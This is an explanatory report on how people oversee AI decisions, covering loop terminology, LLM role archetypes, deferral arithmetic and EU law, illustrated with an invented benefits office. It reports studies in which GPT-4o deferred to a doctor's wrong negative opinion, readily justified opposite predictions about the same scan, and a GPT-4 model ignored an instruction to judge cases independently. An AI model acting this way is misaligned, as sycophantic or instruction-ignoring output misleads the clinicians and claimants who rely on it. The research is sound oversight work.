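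The phrase also combines two meanings. Keeping a colleague "in the loop" means giving them information, usually without expecting them to act, while a control loop exists to change what happens. A company can copy an officer into every decision, say that there is a human in the loop, and let customers assume that the officer has control. Wilson and colleagues call such claims "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They note that the law can encourage the practice, because some GDPR rights apply only to decisions made solely by automated means. Adding a person with no real influence could therefore reduce a claimant's protection.

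Defenders of the terms can accept much of this criticism. Baum and Laux agree that the spatial metaphor obscures more than it reveals, and they keep "in the loop" and "on the loop" only as labels for causal roles. Their definitions work even if the process contains no loop.

Officers' decisions on deferred claims can also become training data for the next version of the model, which creates a loop over a longer period. Wilson and colleagues accept that there is a real loop when people's feedback trains a system, but say that its purpose is learning, not oversight. The study of the statistics tutors suggests that learning and oversight are harder to separate. The loop metaphor is useful there for identifying what was missing, since Faas and colleagues attribute the tutors' doubts to the lack of a "closed loop" between their corrections, the assistant's behaviour and the students.

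A company can use "human in the loop" as reassurance even when the term is precisely defined. Wilson and colleagues recommend asking who is involved, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect. The benefits office could answer: "An officer sees the recommendation and the payslips, has to sign before any refusal goes out, and can change the amount." That tells the claimant more than "human in the loop" does, and she can check whether it is true.

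### How the sets fit together

The table below places eight versions of the housing claim in each set. The levels come from the older scale for choosing and carrying out an action, and the positions follow the causal definitions where they apply. "Nearest" marks a poor match, and "none" means the set has no such role. For example, "approver" is a poor match for someone who signs every decision, because an agent's approver deals only with selected actions and problems.

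| What happens to the claim | Level | Position | Formal class | Work pattern | Agent user's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system suggests awards and the officer decides freely | 3–4 | In the loop | Endpoint action | Decision support | Nearest: operator |
| The officer has to sign, and can only approve or stop the decision | 5 | In the loop | Trivial monitoring | Nearest: decision support | Nearest: approver |
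| The decision takes effect in two days unless the officer stops it | 6 | On the loop | Trivial monitoring | Nearest: complete automation | None |
| Officer and system settle the claim through a series of questions | Varies by step | In the loop | Involved interaction | None | Collaborator or consultant |
| The system decides clear claims and defers doubtful ones to an officer | Varies by claim | In the loop for deferred claims only | Endpoint action for deferred claims only | Blended decision making | Nearest: approver |
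| The system decides, and an officer reviews a sample each month and adjusts it | Nearest: 8 | On the loop | None | Complete automation | Nearest: observer |
| The system decides and nobody checks | 10 | Out of the loop | None | Complete automation | None |
| Managers decide where the office may use the system | None | In command | None | None | None |

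## What changes when a language model is given a different role?

A benefits office that keeps an officer involved in its decisions still has to choose what to ask the model for. It could ask for a decision, objections to the officer's decision, or a table of the figures on the payslips. In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) studied how such choices affect decisions people make with large language models (LLMs). They describe archetypes, each named after the role it gives the model.

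A research team searched two databases and selected 113 papers from 2023 to 2025 in which a person took part in the decision or would review the model's output. Medicine was the most common field, with 29 papers. One researcher labelled the model's role in each paper, and the team revised the labels over several rounds of discussion to produce a list of 17 archetypes.

### Seventeen roles

The table below sorts the archetypes into four groups by what each leaves the person to do, and applies them to the invented housing claim. Chappidi and colleagues don't use these groups. When the model decides, the person can only accept or reject its answer. When it advises, the person weighs its recommendation against their own judgment. When it structures the person's thinking, the person finds the answer. When it prepares material, the person decides using facts, figures or text from the model.

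| The model | Archetype | General role | In the housing claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decides | Model | Predicts an outcome from data | Predicts whether the claimant qualifies |
| Decides | Role taker | Answers as a particular kind of person | Answers as an experienced officer |
| Decides | Judge | Rates an output, often another model's | Rates the income estimate as accurate or not |
| Decides | Criteria applicator | Applies a set of rules | Applies the office's rules to the claim |
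| Advises | Second opinion | Gives a further view of the case | Assesses the claim after the officer has |
| Advises | Alternative perspectives | Suggests other options or viewpoints | Lists several ways to count the wages |
| Advises | Counterargument | Argues for the next best answer | Argues for an award when the officer plans to refuse |
| Advises | Minority opinion | Gives weight to an overlooked view | Presents the view of the one officer who would pay |
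| Advises | Consensus generator | Combines several opinions | Drafts a decision that three officers can accept |
| Advises | User aligner | Fits its output to the user's preferences | Recommends what this officer usually decides |
| Structures thinking | Decision scaffolder | Breaks the decision into steps | Takes the officer through income, rent and savings |
| Structures thinking | Implicit reasoner | Points out what matters but gives no answer | Draws attention to the large payment in March |
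| Prepares material | Data processor | Puts data into a usable form | Copies the payslips into a table |
| Prepares material | Formalizer | Turns a problem into variables and formulas | Writes the income rules as a formula |
| Prepares material | Knowledge checker | Supplies or confirms facts | Looks up the rule on overdue wages |
| Prepares material | Explainer | Gives reasons for a prediction, its own or another model's | Explains why the income estimate is so high |
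| Prepares material | Communicator | Puts a result into words for an audience | Explains the decision to the claimant in plain language |

Some archetypes could go in another group. A consensus generator makes the decision unless the officers vote on its draft, in which case it only advises. The "second opinion" archetype includes systems that choose which cases a person should look at, and choosing cases gives the model far more control than commenting on an officer's decision.

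Even in the last group of roles, which look the safest, a model that only fills in a table could count the overdue wages as regular income.

Of the 113 papers, 48 combined at least two archetypes and 11 combined at least three. The most common pair, found in eight papers, was making a prediction and then explaining it. A model explained its own prediction in 19 papers, making this one of the most common roles overall, while only two papers used an implicit reasoner. The counts cover what researchers have studied, which may differ from what companies sell.

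### The same reports with different prompts

To test whether a model's role affects its answers, Chappidi and colleagues gave GPT-4o the same medical task in several roles. The model had to decide from a written report on a chest scan whether the patient had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in an artery of the lung. The researchers took reports from Stanford Hospital and removed every one containing the letters "embol", because most of those stated the answer. From the rest, they drew 50 reports of patients with an embolism and 50 of patients without one.

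Each role had its own prompt, and the researchers set the temperature to zero. As a model, GPT-4o answered "positive" or "negative". As a role taker, it did the same but was also told that it was a doctor. As a judge, it rated another AI's prediction as accurate or inaccurate, and as a second opinion, it was told a doctor's conclusion before giving its own answer. The last two roles each had two versions, one where the AI's or doctor's conclusion was always negative and one where it was always positive, so that conclusion was wrong for half the patients.

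The published rates correspond to these numbers of patients:

| Role | Embolisms missed, of 50 | False alarms, of 50 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 6 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Role taker | 6 | 0 | 0.94 |
| Explainer of its own prediction | 7 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Judge of a negative prediction | 6 | 7 | 0.87 |
| Judge of a positive prediction | 3 | 2 | 0.95 |
| Second opinion after a negative one | 10 | 0 | 0.90 |
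| Second opinion after a positive one | 5 | 1 | 0.94 |

Telling GPT-4o that it was a doctor made almost no difference. Some papers in the review likewise found little evidence that such personas reliably improve a model's answers, though assigning one is among the easiest and most popular ways to set up a model.

A team shouldn't rely only on how often the judge agrees with the system, because that rate can stay the same while the number of mistakes changes. In both versions of the judge, GPT-4o rated 49 of the 100 predictions as accurate, but it made 13 mistakes when the predictions were negative and only five when they were positive.

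### When the model knows what the doctor thinks

In the second-opinion test, sensitivity is the share of embolisms that GPT-4o found. It was 0.90 when the prompt stated that a doctor had found an embolism and 0.80 when it stated that the doctor had found none, a difference of five embolisms in 50. With no doctor in the prompt, sensitivity was 0.88, so most of the change came from the negative opinion. Patients need a second opinion most when the first doctor has missed something, and GPT-4o missed the most embolisms in that situation, though it still contradicted the doctor on 40 of the 50.

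The paper's agreement rates for this role appear to be the wrong way round. It lists 0.46 for the negative version and 0.60 for the positive one, but the other results give the opposite:

- After a negative opinion, GPT-4o answered "negative" for the 10 embolisms it missed and for all 50 patients without one. It agreed with the doctor in 60 of 100 cases, a rate of 0.60.
- After a positive opinion, it answered "positive" for the 45 embolisms it found and for one false alarm. It agreed in 46 of 100 cases, a rate of 0.46.

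The recomputed rates also match the paper's text, which describes the model as more likely to defer to a doctor who had found nothing. However, they exaggerate the difference in deference, because GPT-4o already answered "negative" 55 times when the prompt mentioned no doctor. The negative opinion raised that count to 60, and the positive opinion raised the number of "positive" answers from 45 to 46.

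Only six reports received different answers in the two versions, and five of the six were for patients who had an embolism. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but it comes from one of 21 comparisons between roles, so chance may explain part of it.

Overall accuracy can also mislead, because only about 5% of the difficult reports came from patients with an embolism, compared with half in the test. Among 1,000 such reports, 50 would be positive. At the test's error rates, GPT-4o would miss 10 embolisms after negative opinions and raise no false alarms, making it 99% accurate. After positive opinions, it would miss only five but raise about 19 false alarms, making it 97.6% accurate. The false-alarm figure is rough because it comes from a single report, but GPT-4o could easily be more accurate overall after negative opinions, even though it would miss twice as many embolisms.

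The test covers one older model and one task. Each role had only one wording, so the differences may be due to particular phrases as much as to the roles. The results show that a prompt that assigns a different role can change what a model produces, but because no doctor saw the answers, they don't show that doctors would make better decisions with one role than with another.

### Second opinions for real doctors

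In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American physicians worked through up to six written cases based on real patients, with a customised version of GPT-4. In one group, the model gave its diagnoses before the doctors gave theirs. In the other, the doctors entered their answers first and could revise them after seeing the model's. The model could also compare the two sets of diagnoses and criticise both.

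Doctors averaged 85% when the model's opinion came first and 82% when it came second, a difference that was not statistically significant. Doctors using only conventional resources, such as medical websites, averaged 75%. The 75% comes from the initial answers of the doctors who later received a second opinion, so some of their improvement to 82% may have come from looking at the case again. The model alone averaged 87%.

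The doctor's initial diagnoses influenced the model's second opinions, which were meant to be independent. *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, quotes the model's instructions to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the model had received them, and 3% of the time when it hadn't. A doctor who takes this overlap as confirmation is therefore relying partly on their own opinion.

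The obvious remedy is to send the model only the case and compare its answer with the doctor's afterward. The doctor could still answer first, so neither would influence the other. Everett and colleagues didn't test this arrangement, but it is probably safer than relying on an instruction that the model may not follow.

In their results, doctors scored 8.9 percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the model went first, but this doesn't settle who should go first. The model was better than the doctors at these cases, so following it more closely would tend to raise their scores. Following a weaker model more closely could lower them. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 healthcare studies in which clinicians did better when they considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment than when one handed the case to the other.

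A second opinion can also make a decision worse. *AI Consilium* (2026) warns that a plausible second opinion may mislead a physician. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases, though they rose in 52.

Doctors who use a newer model may still score lower than the model does alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians scored 37.2% on kidney cases without GPT-5 and 57.5% with its help, while GPT-5 alone scored 77.1%.

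### Asking the model to disagree

A devil's advocate argues against whatever a group is about to decide. People often do this badly because they struggle to argue for points they don't believe and may annoy their colleagues. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) therefore suggests using AI instead.

The evidence so far is mixed. Chappidi and colleagues describe an experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which groups received an AI recommendation and a language model acted as devil's advocate. The language model helped groups decide more accurately when it argued against the AI's recommendation, but did little to improve how they used the recommendation when it argued against the majority of the group. Participants also tended to treat the language model as a person, which may have made them feel challenged and less willing to discuss the decision.

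In another experiment in the review, Si and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong explanations when they saw arguments for every possible answer. But the model often failed to produce accurate counterarguments. This is a basic difficulty with the role, since a model that must always object will also object to good decisions. If a group is right nine times out of ten, nine out of ten objections will be to correct decisions, and people may stop listening before the model objects to a wrong one.

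In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied groups in which disagreement is risky. They put 96 people into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", to discuss decisions such as which candidate to promote to team leader. In one version, a language model joined the chat after every eight messages with a question that challenged the emerging consensus. In another, the junior could also send it a private objection, which it reworded and posted as its own.

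The model's own counterarguments improved the atmosphere and made participants more satisfied. When the model passed on the junior's objections, juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. Hiding the source protects the junior's identity, but seniors who dismiss the objection as the chatbot's don't know that it came from the junior. The study measured how people experienced the discussion, so it can't show whether the groups made better decisions.

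### Seven design choices

From the review and the radiology test, Chappidi and colleagues derive seven dimensions that designers should consider. Each involves a trade-off:

| Dimension | One direction | The other direction |
|---|---|---|
| Decision control | The model gives an answer, which is quick, but people may accept it without thinking | The model only prepares or structures the decision, which leaves people more control and more work |
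| Source of knowledge | The model's training is easy to use but hard to inspect | Outside documents suit specialised work, but the team has to find and maintain them |
| Verification or diversity | Narrowing the options suits questions with one right answer, but may lead to a wrong one | Broadening them brings in overlooked views, but simulated opinions may replace those of real people |
| Cognitive easing or forcing | Less effort for the user, but more risk of over-reliance | More careful thought, but also fatigue and a risk that people reject good advice |
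| Social position | A deferential model is easy to work with but may repeat the user's mistakes | A critical one may catch them, but people may resent it |
| Position in a group | Building consensus helps a group finish, but can favour the majority | Supporting dissent brings out more views, but can make dissenters feel exposed |
| Agreement or disagreement | Agreement suits matters of taste, such as film recommendations | Disagreement helps with matters of fact if the objections are sound |

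Designers can't choose these dimensions separately. For example, turning a second opinion into a counterargument makes the user think harder, the model more critical and disagreement more likely. Chappidi and colleagues offer the dimensions as a list of things to discuss and don't say how to weigh them against one another.

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) studied decision control by comparing three roles for the same language model. In the study, 243 people played bargaining games in groups of three, trading coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The model acted as an advisor that suggested moves, a coach that commented on a player's planned move, or a delegate that made moves for the player, who could not veto them. On any turn, players could choose to play without the model.

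When asked which role they would use again, 44% of participants chose the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while the rest wanted none of them. But only the delegate seemed to increase what groups earned. Earlier groups without AI had achieved 54% of the possible gains, and groups with the delegate achieved about eight percentage points more. The increase was statistically significant by itself (p = 0.033) but not after correction for testing three roles (p = 0.10).

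Zhu, Thain and colleagues attribute the difference to a "human filter", their term for players changing or ignoring good suggestions from an advisor or coach. Time pressure may have contributed, since players had 60 seconds to make an offer and spent about 11 of those waiting for the model, which left less time to consider its advice. The delegate acted directly, so its users had nothing to review.

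Adding outside sources, the second dimension, can make a model's advice more persuasive whether it is right or wrong. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered questions with and without a model's help. When they thought a cited source supported the model's answer, they were more likely to adopt correct advice (77%, against 34%) but much less likely to resist wrong advice (35%, against 92%). The physicians judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so these figures may partly reflect how plausible they already found the answer.

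Explanations make a decision easier but have a similar drawback. In another part of the radiology test, Chappidi and colleagues told GPT-4o that an AI had made a positive or negative prediction and asked it to explain why. For one report, it described a small gap in the blood flow on the scan as "indicative of a pulmonary embolism" when the prediction was positive, but wrote that the same gap might not be enough for a definite diagnosis when the prediction was negative. Some explanations pointed out a likely error in the prediction, but a doctor who sees only one explanation can't tell whether the model would have justified the opposite prediction just as readily.

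## How does a designer choose the person's role?

Before designing any screens, a team can largely determine a person's role by answering six questions about the decision.

| Question | An answer and the role it favours | The opposite answer and the role it favours |
|---|---|---|
| How much harm does an error do, and can anyone undo it? | Serious or permanent: a person acts before the decision takes effect | Minor and easy to undo: the system acts and people correct it |
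| How many decisions are there, and how fast must they be? | Few, with time to think: a person makes each one with the model's advice | Many: a person handles selected cases. Too fast for anyone to react: people set limits in advance |
| Does the person know something the model doesn't? | Yes: that person decides the cases where the knowledge matters | No: people monitor overall results |
| Can a person see an error at the time? | Yes: approval or a veto can work | No: people check results later, then adjust or suspend the system |
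| Do low confidence scores pick out the errors? | Yes: the system defers low-scoring cases | No: people review every case or a random sample |
| What does the law require? | A person with real influence on each decision | Effective supervision of the system |

When assessing harm, a designer has to consider everyone a mistake affects. The benefits office can easily undo a wrong refusal by paying what it owes after an appeal, but a claimant who has lost her flat in the meantime can't undo that loss. Wrong awards also become harder to reverse with time, because the office would have to recover money that people have already spent on rent.

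Designers can sometimes make a decision more reversible. If the office holds every letter until the evening, an officer has a few hours to stop a refusal. A veto may then be enough in cases that would otherwise need approval in advance.

An officer who can see the payslips or contact the employer often has information that the model lacks. Sometimes the claimant has the missing information. The woman with the overdue wages could explain the March payment in one sentence, so showing her the estimate before the decision might prevent more errors than adding another officer.

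Whether a person can see an error depends on the task as well as the screen. A payslip may show plainly that a payment is for overdue wages. But when a model predicts that a patient will return to hospital, nobody can confirm the prediction from the file, because the patient hasn't had time to return. A reviewer might notice that the file belongs to another patient, but most wrong predictions will become apparent only weeks later.

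A team can use past cases to check whether low confidence scores point to errors. It sorts the cases by score and counts how many of the errors fall in the lowest-scoring fifth. If only about a fifth of the errors are there, the scores are no better than chance at finding mistakes.

### When the answers conflict

Emergency braking can prevent or cause permanent harm, which favours requiring a person's approval. But nobody could give approval in time, so the need for speed takes priority and the system has to brake without it.

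Wrong decisions on benefit claims can do serious harm, and the office handles many claims. It can give officers different roles for different outcomes, such as deciding every refusal but checking only a sample of awards. This makes sense if wrong refusals do more harm than wrong awards and refusals are few enough for officers to read properly.

Some conflicts have no such solution. Suppose errors do serious harm, nobody can see them at the time, and the confidence scores don't help identify them. An officer who had to approve every decision would have no way to judge whether it was right, and an officer with a veto wouldn't know which claims to use it on. The office should then give the model a smaller job, such as sorting documents, or not use it at all.

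### A thousand claims a day

Suppose the office decides 1,000 claims a day and the model gets 80 of them wrong. The office is considering four arrangements, and all the figures are invented:

- **No review.** All 80 errors remain.
- **Approval of every claim.** Officers spend two minutes on each claim. They catch 40% of the errors, or 32, and wrongly change 1% of the 920 correct outputs, or about 9. That leaves 48 + 9 = 57 errors.
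- **Deferral of 200 claims.** Officers spend ten minutes on each of the 200 claims with the lowest confidence scores and decide them themselves. These claims contain 50 of the model's errors, so 30 remain among the other 800. The officers get 10% of their own 200 decisions wrong, which adds 20 and makes 50 errors in total.
- **A random audit.** An officer checks 50 claims chosen at random and finds about four errors.

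Approval and deferral both take 2,000 minutes a day, or about 33 hours. Deferral leaves seven fewer errors because officers spend that time on a fifth as many claims, and those claims contain most of the model's errors. The model is wrong in 25% of the deferred claims but in fewer than 4% of the rest.

This advantage depends on how well officers decide the deferred claims. If e is the share they get wrong, deferral leaves 30 + 200e errors. Approval leaves 57.2 before rounding, so the two are equal when

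30 + 200e = 57.2

e = 0.136

Deferral therefore loses its advantage once officers get more than about 13.6% of the deferred claims wrong. That could easily happen, because claims that are hard for the model may also be hard for people. An officer who gets 10% of all claims wrong may do much worse on these 200, so the office needs to measure e on the deferred claims alone.

The comparison is sensitive to other assumptions too:

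| Assumption changed | Errors left by approval | Errors left by deferral |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57 | 50 |
| Officers get 20% of deferred claims wrong | 57 | 70 |
| The 200 deferred claims contain only 43 of the model's errors | 57 | 57 |
| Confidence scores are no better than chance | 57 | 84 |
| Officers who approve every claim catch 49% of errors | 50 | 50 |

If the scores are no better than chance, the deferred claims contain only 16 of the 80 errors. Officers remove those 16 and make 20 of their own, so the office would have fewer errors with no review. Approval also increases the number of errors if officers catch 32 but wrongly change more than about 3.5% of the correct outputs.

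Total error counts also don't show whom the errors affect. If the 30 errors that remain in the automatic decisions after deferral mostly affect people with overdue wages, that group will keep getting wrong decisions.

### What a random audit can find

The audit barely reduces the number of errors. Even if the officer corrects all four errors before the letters go out, 76 remain. The audit takes about eight hours, at ten minutes a claim, and gives the office an estimate of how often the model is wrong.

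Daily results vary a lot by chance. Even if the model hasn't changed, the officer will find eight or more errors on about one working day a month, so a single bad day isn't evidence of a decline. Weekly totals are more informative. In a five-day week, the audit covers 250 claims and should find about 20 errors, or about 30 if the model's error rate has risen from 8% to 12%. An unchanged model would produce 30 or more errors in only about one week in fifty.

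An officer who misses half the errors in the audit will underestimate the error rate, but can still notice a rise if the share missed stays about the same. The audit is much worse at finding rare mistakes. A mistake that affects one claim in 5,000 would turn up about once in 100 working days, so the office also needs complaints and appeals to find it.

Deferral makes an audit more necessary, because officers otherwise see only claims with low scores. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with this kind of feedback in language models that share work with busy experts. The paper's system learns from experts' answers only in the cases it passes to them, and only after they finish. If the benefits model began to make more mistakes with high confidence, the officers would see nothing unusual in their 200 decisions. Auditing 50 of the 800 automatic decisions would find about two errors a day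 at first, and more if those decisions got worse.

### Ten patterns for involving people

In *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, Andersen and Maalej (2023) call the arrangement with 200 deferred claims "Active Moderation". It is one of ten software engineering patterns, or reusable solutions to common problems, that they collected from their own projects and the first 100 results of a literature search.

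| Stage | Pattern | What people do | Main difficulty or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Active Learning | Label the examples that the model is likely to learn most from | Tedious in large numbers |
| Training | Visual Interactive Learning | Choose examples to label from a visual display of the data | The display becomes cluttered, and people may need training to read it |
| Training | Trick the Model | Look for inputs that make the model fail | Takes extra time, and retraining may have side effects |
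| Training | Prompt-based Learning | Write prompts for a large model that others have already trained | May take many attempts and give misleading results |
| Operation | Recommendation System | Make every decision, with suggestions from the model | Too slow for large workloads, and people may trust false evidence |
| Operation | Active Moderation | Decide the cases the model is unsure about | Misses some mistakes, and near-perfect accuracy takes a lot of work |
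| Operation | Thumbs Up or Down | Confirm or correct outputs while using the product | Corrections distract people from their task |
| Operation | Continuous Learning | Label new cases so that developers can retrain the model regularly | Frequent retraining is expensive |
| Collaboration | Instance-based Explanation | Read the reasons for an output, or how uncertain it is | May convince people that a wrong output is right |
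| Collaboration | Crowd Agreement | Label the same case independently, then settle differences | Takes several people's time for one case |

Andersen and Maalej use "human in the loop" for any arrangement where people's feedback affects what a model learns or outputs. Only some of these patterns meet the narrower definition, in which no decision takes effect without a person. Under Active Moderation, for instance, decisions on 800 of the 1,000 claims would take effect without an officer.

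Each operation pattern fits different answers to the six questions. Andersen and Maalej recommend a Recommendation System for difficult decisions with serious consequences, such as medical diagnosis, where an expert is responsible for the result. Active Moderation suits large workloads that need more accuracy than the model can provide, such as deciding whether to block users of an online forum. Amazon sells a service that works this way. Thumbs Up or Down fits products like Google Translate, whose users can correct a sentence before they use it.

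They explain that in Active Moderation, confident predictions don't need a manual check because they are likely to be right. Most are right, but in the benefits office three in eight of the errors are among them. Trick the Model is useful here because testers concentrate on inputs where the model is confident and wrong. Before launch, officers could invent claims with overdue wages, holiday pay or a second job and see which ones the model misjudges. The team could then send every claim of that kind to an officer, whatever its score.

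Chiodo and colleagues point out that none of the ten patterns lets a person abort a task instead of correcting it. The patterns therefore assume that the reviewer can do the task as well as the machine can. Someone who notices that an income estimate of €40,000 a month must be wrong may not know how to calculate the right one. An office could still make use of people who can recognise errors but not correct them by letting them stop the decision and pass it to a specialist.

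The catalogue also contains no random audit. Continuous Learning comes closest, but it is meant to supply new training examples, and the examples that users happen to correct are a poor basis for estimating an error rate. Andersen and Maalej describe the catalogue as incomplete and leave tests of its usefulness to later work, so it is better evidence of what developers build than of what works.

### Deferral by a fixed threshold

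The simplest way to defer cases is to set a confidence threshold and send everything below it to a person. To choose the threshold, let m be the probability that the model is wrong about a claim and h the probability that an officer would be wrong. L is the loss from a wrong decision, and t is the cost of the officer's time in the same units. Deferring is better than deciding automatically when

mL > hL + t

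m > h + t/L

Suppose officers get 10% of claims wrong, a review takes ten minutes (t), and a wrong decision does as much harm as losing five hours (L). Then t/L is 10/300, or about 0.03. Adding this to the officers' error rate gives about 13%, so the system should defer any claim it has more than a 13% chance of getting wrong. If its scores are well calibrated, these are the claims that score below about 0.87.

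The rule resembles Horvitz's for asking a user, except that here the person who answers can also be wrong. If a wrong decision does ten times as much harm, the system should defer claims with more than about a 10.3% chance of error. This threshold never drops below 10%, however great the harm, because below that the officer is more likely than the model to be wrong. The calculation assumes that mistakes by the officer and by the model do equal harm.

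With a fixed threshold, the amount of work varies from day to day. If 350 claims fall below the threshold one day and officers have time for only 200, they have to rush or leave 150 people waiting. The office in the example avoids this by always deferring the 200 claims with the lowest scores, but on a day like that the system will decide 150 claims that it should have deferred.

### Deferral by a trained model

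The threshold rule used one figure for all officers and all claims, but an officer may find some claims much easier than others. Learning-to-defer methods estimate, for each case, whether a person is likely to do better than the model. Some train the model and the deferral rule together. Others, which *To Defer or Not to Defer?* calls post-hoc approaches, leave the model unchanged and learn only when to defer. An office that buys its model from a supplier would probably need a post-hoc approach.

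Two invented claims show how the methods can differ. The fixed threshold here defers any claim that the model has more than a 13% chance of getting wrong.

| Claim | Chance the model is wrong | Chance the officer is wrong | Fixed threshold | Trained deferral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overdue wages that the payslip clearly labels | 10% | 2% | System decides | Officer decides |
| Self-employed income in three currencies | 30% | 40% | Officer decides | System decides |

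The trained method makes the better choice both times, although the second claim needs a specialist or more information from the claimant. A deferral method can choose only among the people and systems the office makes available.

Such a method needs more data than a threshold does. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that developers have examples with both the right answers and the experts' answers, and that conditions stay the same after training. The benefits office would have to get officers to decide a set of past claims without seeing the model's output. It would also need another source for the right answers, such as appeal rulings. If the office used the officers' decisions as the right answers, the method would learn that officers are never wrong and defer to them far too much.

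The assumption of stable conditions is also doubtful, because officers get tired, gain experience and change jobs. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) addresses experts who change over time, and it cites another 2026 method that accounts for fatigue. Until such methods are known to work in practice, an office would be wise to repeat its measurements whenever its staff or working hours change.

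*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) compares the two kinds of deferral on a set of small images that people had labelled. The researchers divided the labels into three groups, treated each group as one expert, and added errors so that each expert labelled only four of the ten kinds of image well. The penalty for consulting an expert was one twentieth of the penalty for a mistake. The simple method accepted the classifier's label if its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise picked an expert at random. The trained method learned which expert suited which image, so the experts it consulted were substantially more accurate.

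This result supports sending cases to people who know the subject, but it doesn't show that an office needs a trained model to do so. Few managers would assign a pension claim to an officer at random, so a threshold combined with a list of each officer's specialities would have been a stronger comparison. The experts were also simulated from recorded labels, with artificial gaps in their knowledge. Real reviewers work through a queue, get interrupted and may see the model's answer before giving their own, any of which could affect their accuracy.

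*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* also warns that error rates may differ between groups of people, and that it may be unclear who is responsible when a model and a person share a decision. Waiting times can also differ. If the benefits model is usually unsure about self-employed claimants, they will wait for an officer while employees get an answer at once.

### What EU law requires

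Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems. A system that assesses eligibility for housing benefit would almost certainly be one, because the Act's list of high-risk uses, Annex III, includes access to essential public benefits. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires designers to make effective oversight possible while such a system is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

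- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe stop

Article 14 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. A person doesn't have to approve every decision, so approval, deferral and supervision could all comply. A stop button alone probably wouldn't, because it is only one item on the article's list. An officer who can approve claims but can't see the payslips would also have trouble interpreting the output or knowing when to override it.

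The law is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. A wrong match can do great harm in these areas, so a designer may want a second check even if the law doesn't require one.

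None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, sets these dates:

| System | When the high-risk duties apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as eligibility for benefits | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems already in use by the relevant date | Only after a significant change to their design |
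| Systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if nothing has changed |

A benefits office that installs its system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change it therefore has until August 2030 to comply. One reason for the delay is that technical standards for meeting the requirements are late. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, according to that month's update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Designers still have no official standard for judging whether oversight is effective.

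Article 22 of the GDPR, which already applies, generally prohibits decisions about individuals based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. With a contract or consent, the person must still be able to have a human intervene, give their own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

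A person's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if that involvement is meaningful. Chiodo and colleagues interpret this as requiring more than the power to approve or stop a decision. They discuss a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores. Lenders made the final decisions on loans, but the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied on it heavily. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that involving people at several points in the system might have avoided the problem.

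Deferral leaves the fewest errors in the benefits office, but it also produces 800 solely automated decisions a day. Article 22 restricts such decisions when they have legal effects, as both awards and refusals do, so the office would need a law that authorises them. If officers had to approve every output instead, the office might avoid this requirement, since they would change about 41 outputs a day, but a court could still ask whether two minutes is enough for a meaningful decision.

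The office could combine the two by having officers approve the 800 claims as well. If they performed as they do in the approval arrangement, they would catch 12 of the 30 remaining errors and make about eight new ones. Total errors would fall from 50 to about 46, and the reviews would take 27 extra hours a day. This would help the office's legal position more than its claimants, who might benefit more from a quick and simple way to have an officer reconsider a decision.

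The EU may change Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that a European Commission proposal would move the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise among member states appeared to drop that change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 and will next negotiate with the European Parliament (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Until a new law is in place, an office that wants to send only its doubtful claims to a person has to justify its automatic decisions on the rest under the existing Article 22.

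## Do people in these roles catch the model's mistakes?

People catch some of a model's mistakes, but they also reject some of its correct outputs. The number of mistakes caught therefore doesn't show whether involving a person helps. A better test is to compare how well the person and model perform as a team with how well each performs alone.

### People who decide with a model's advice

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, made this comparison across 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments didn't use generative AI. They measured differences with Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores vary.

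People with AI did better than people alone, with a g of 0.64. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would outscore about 74% of people working alone. But the combination did worse than whichever of the two was better alone:

| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 |
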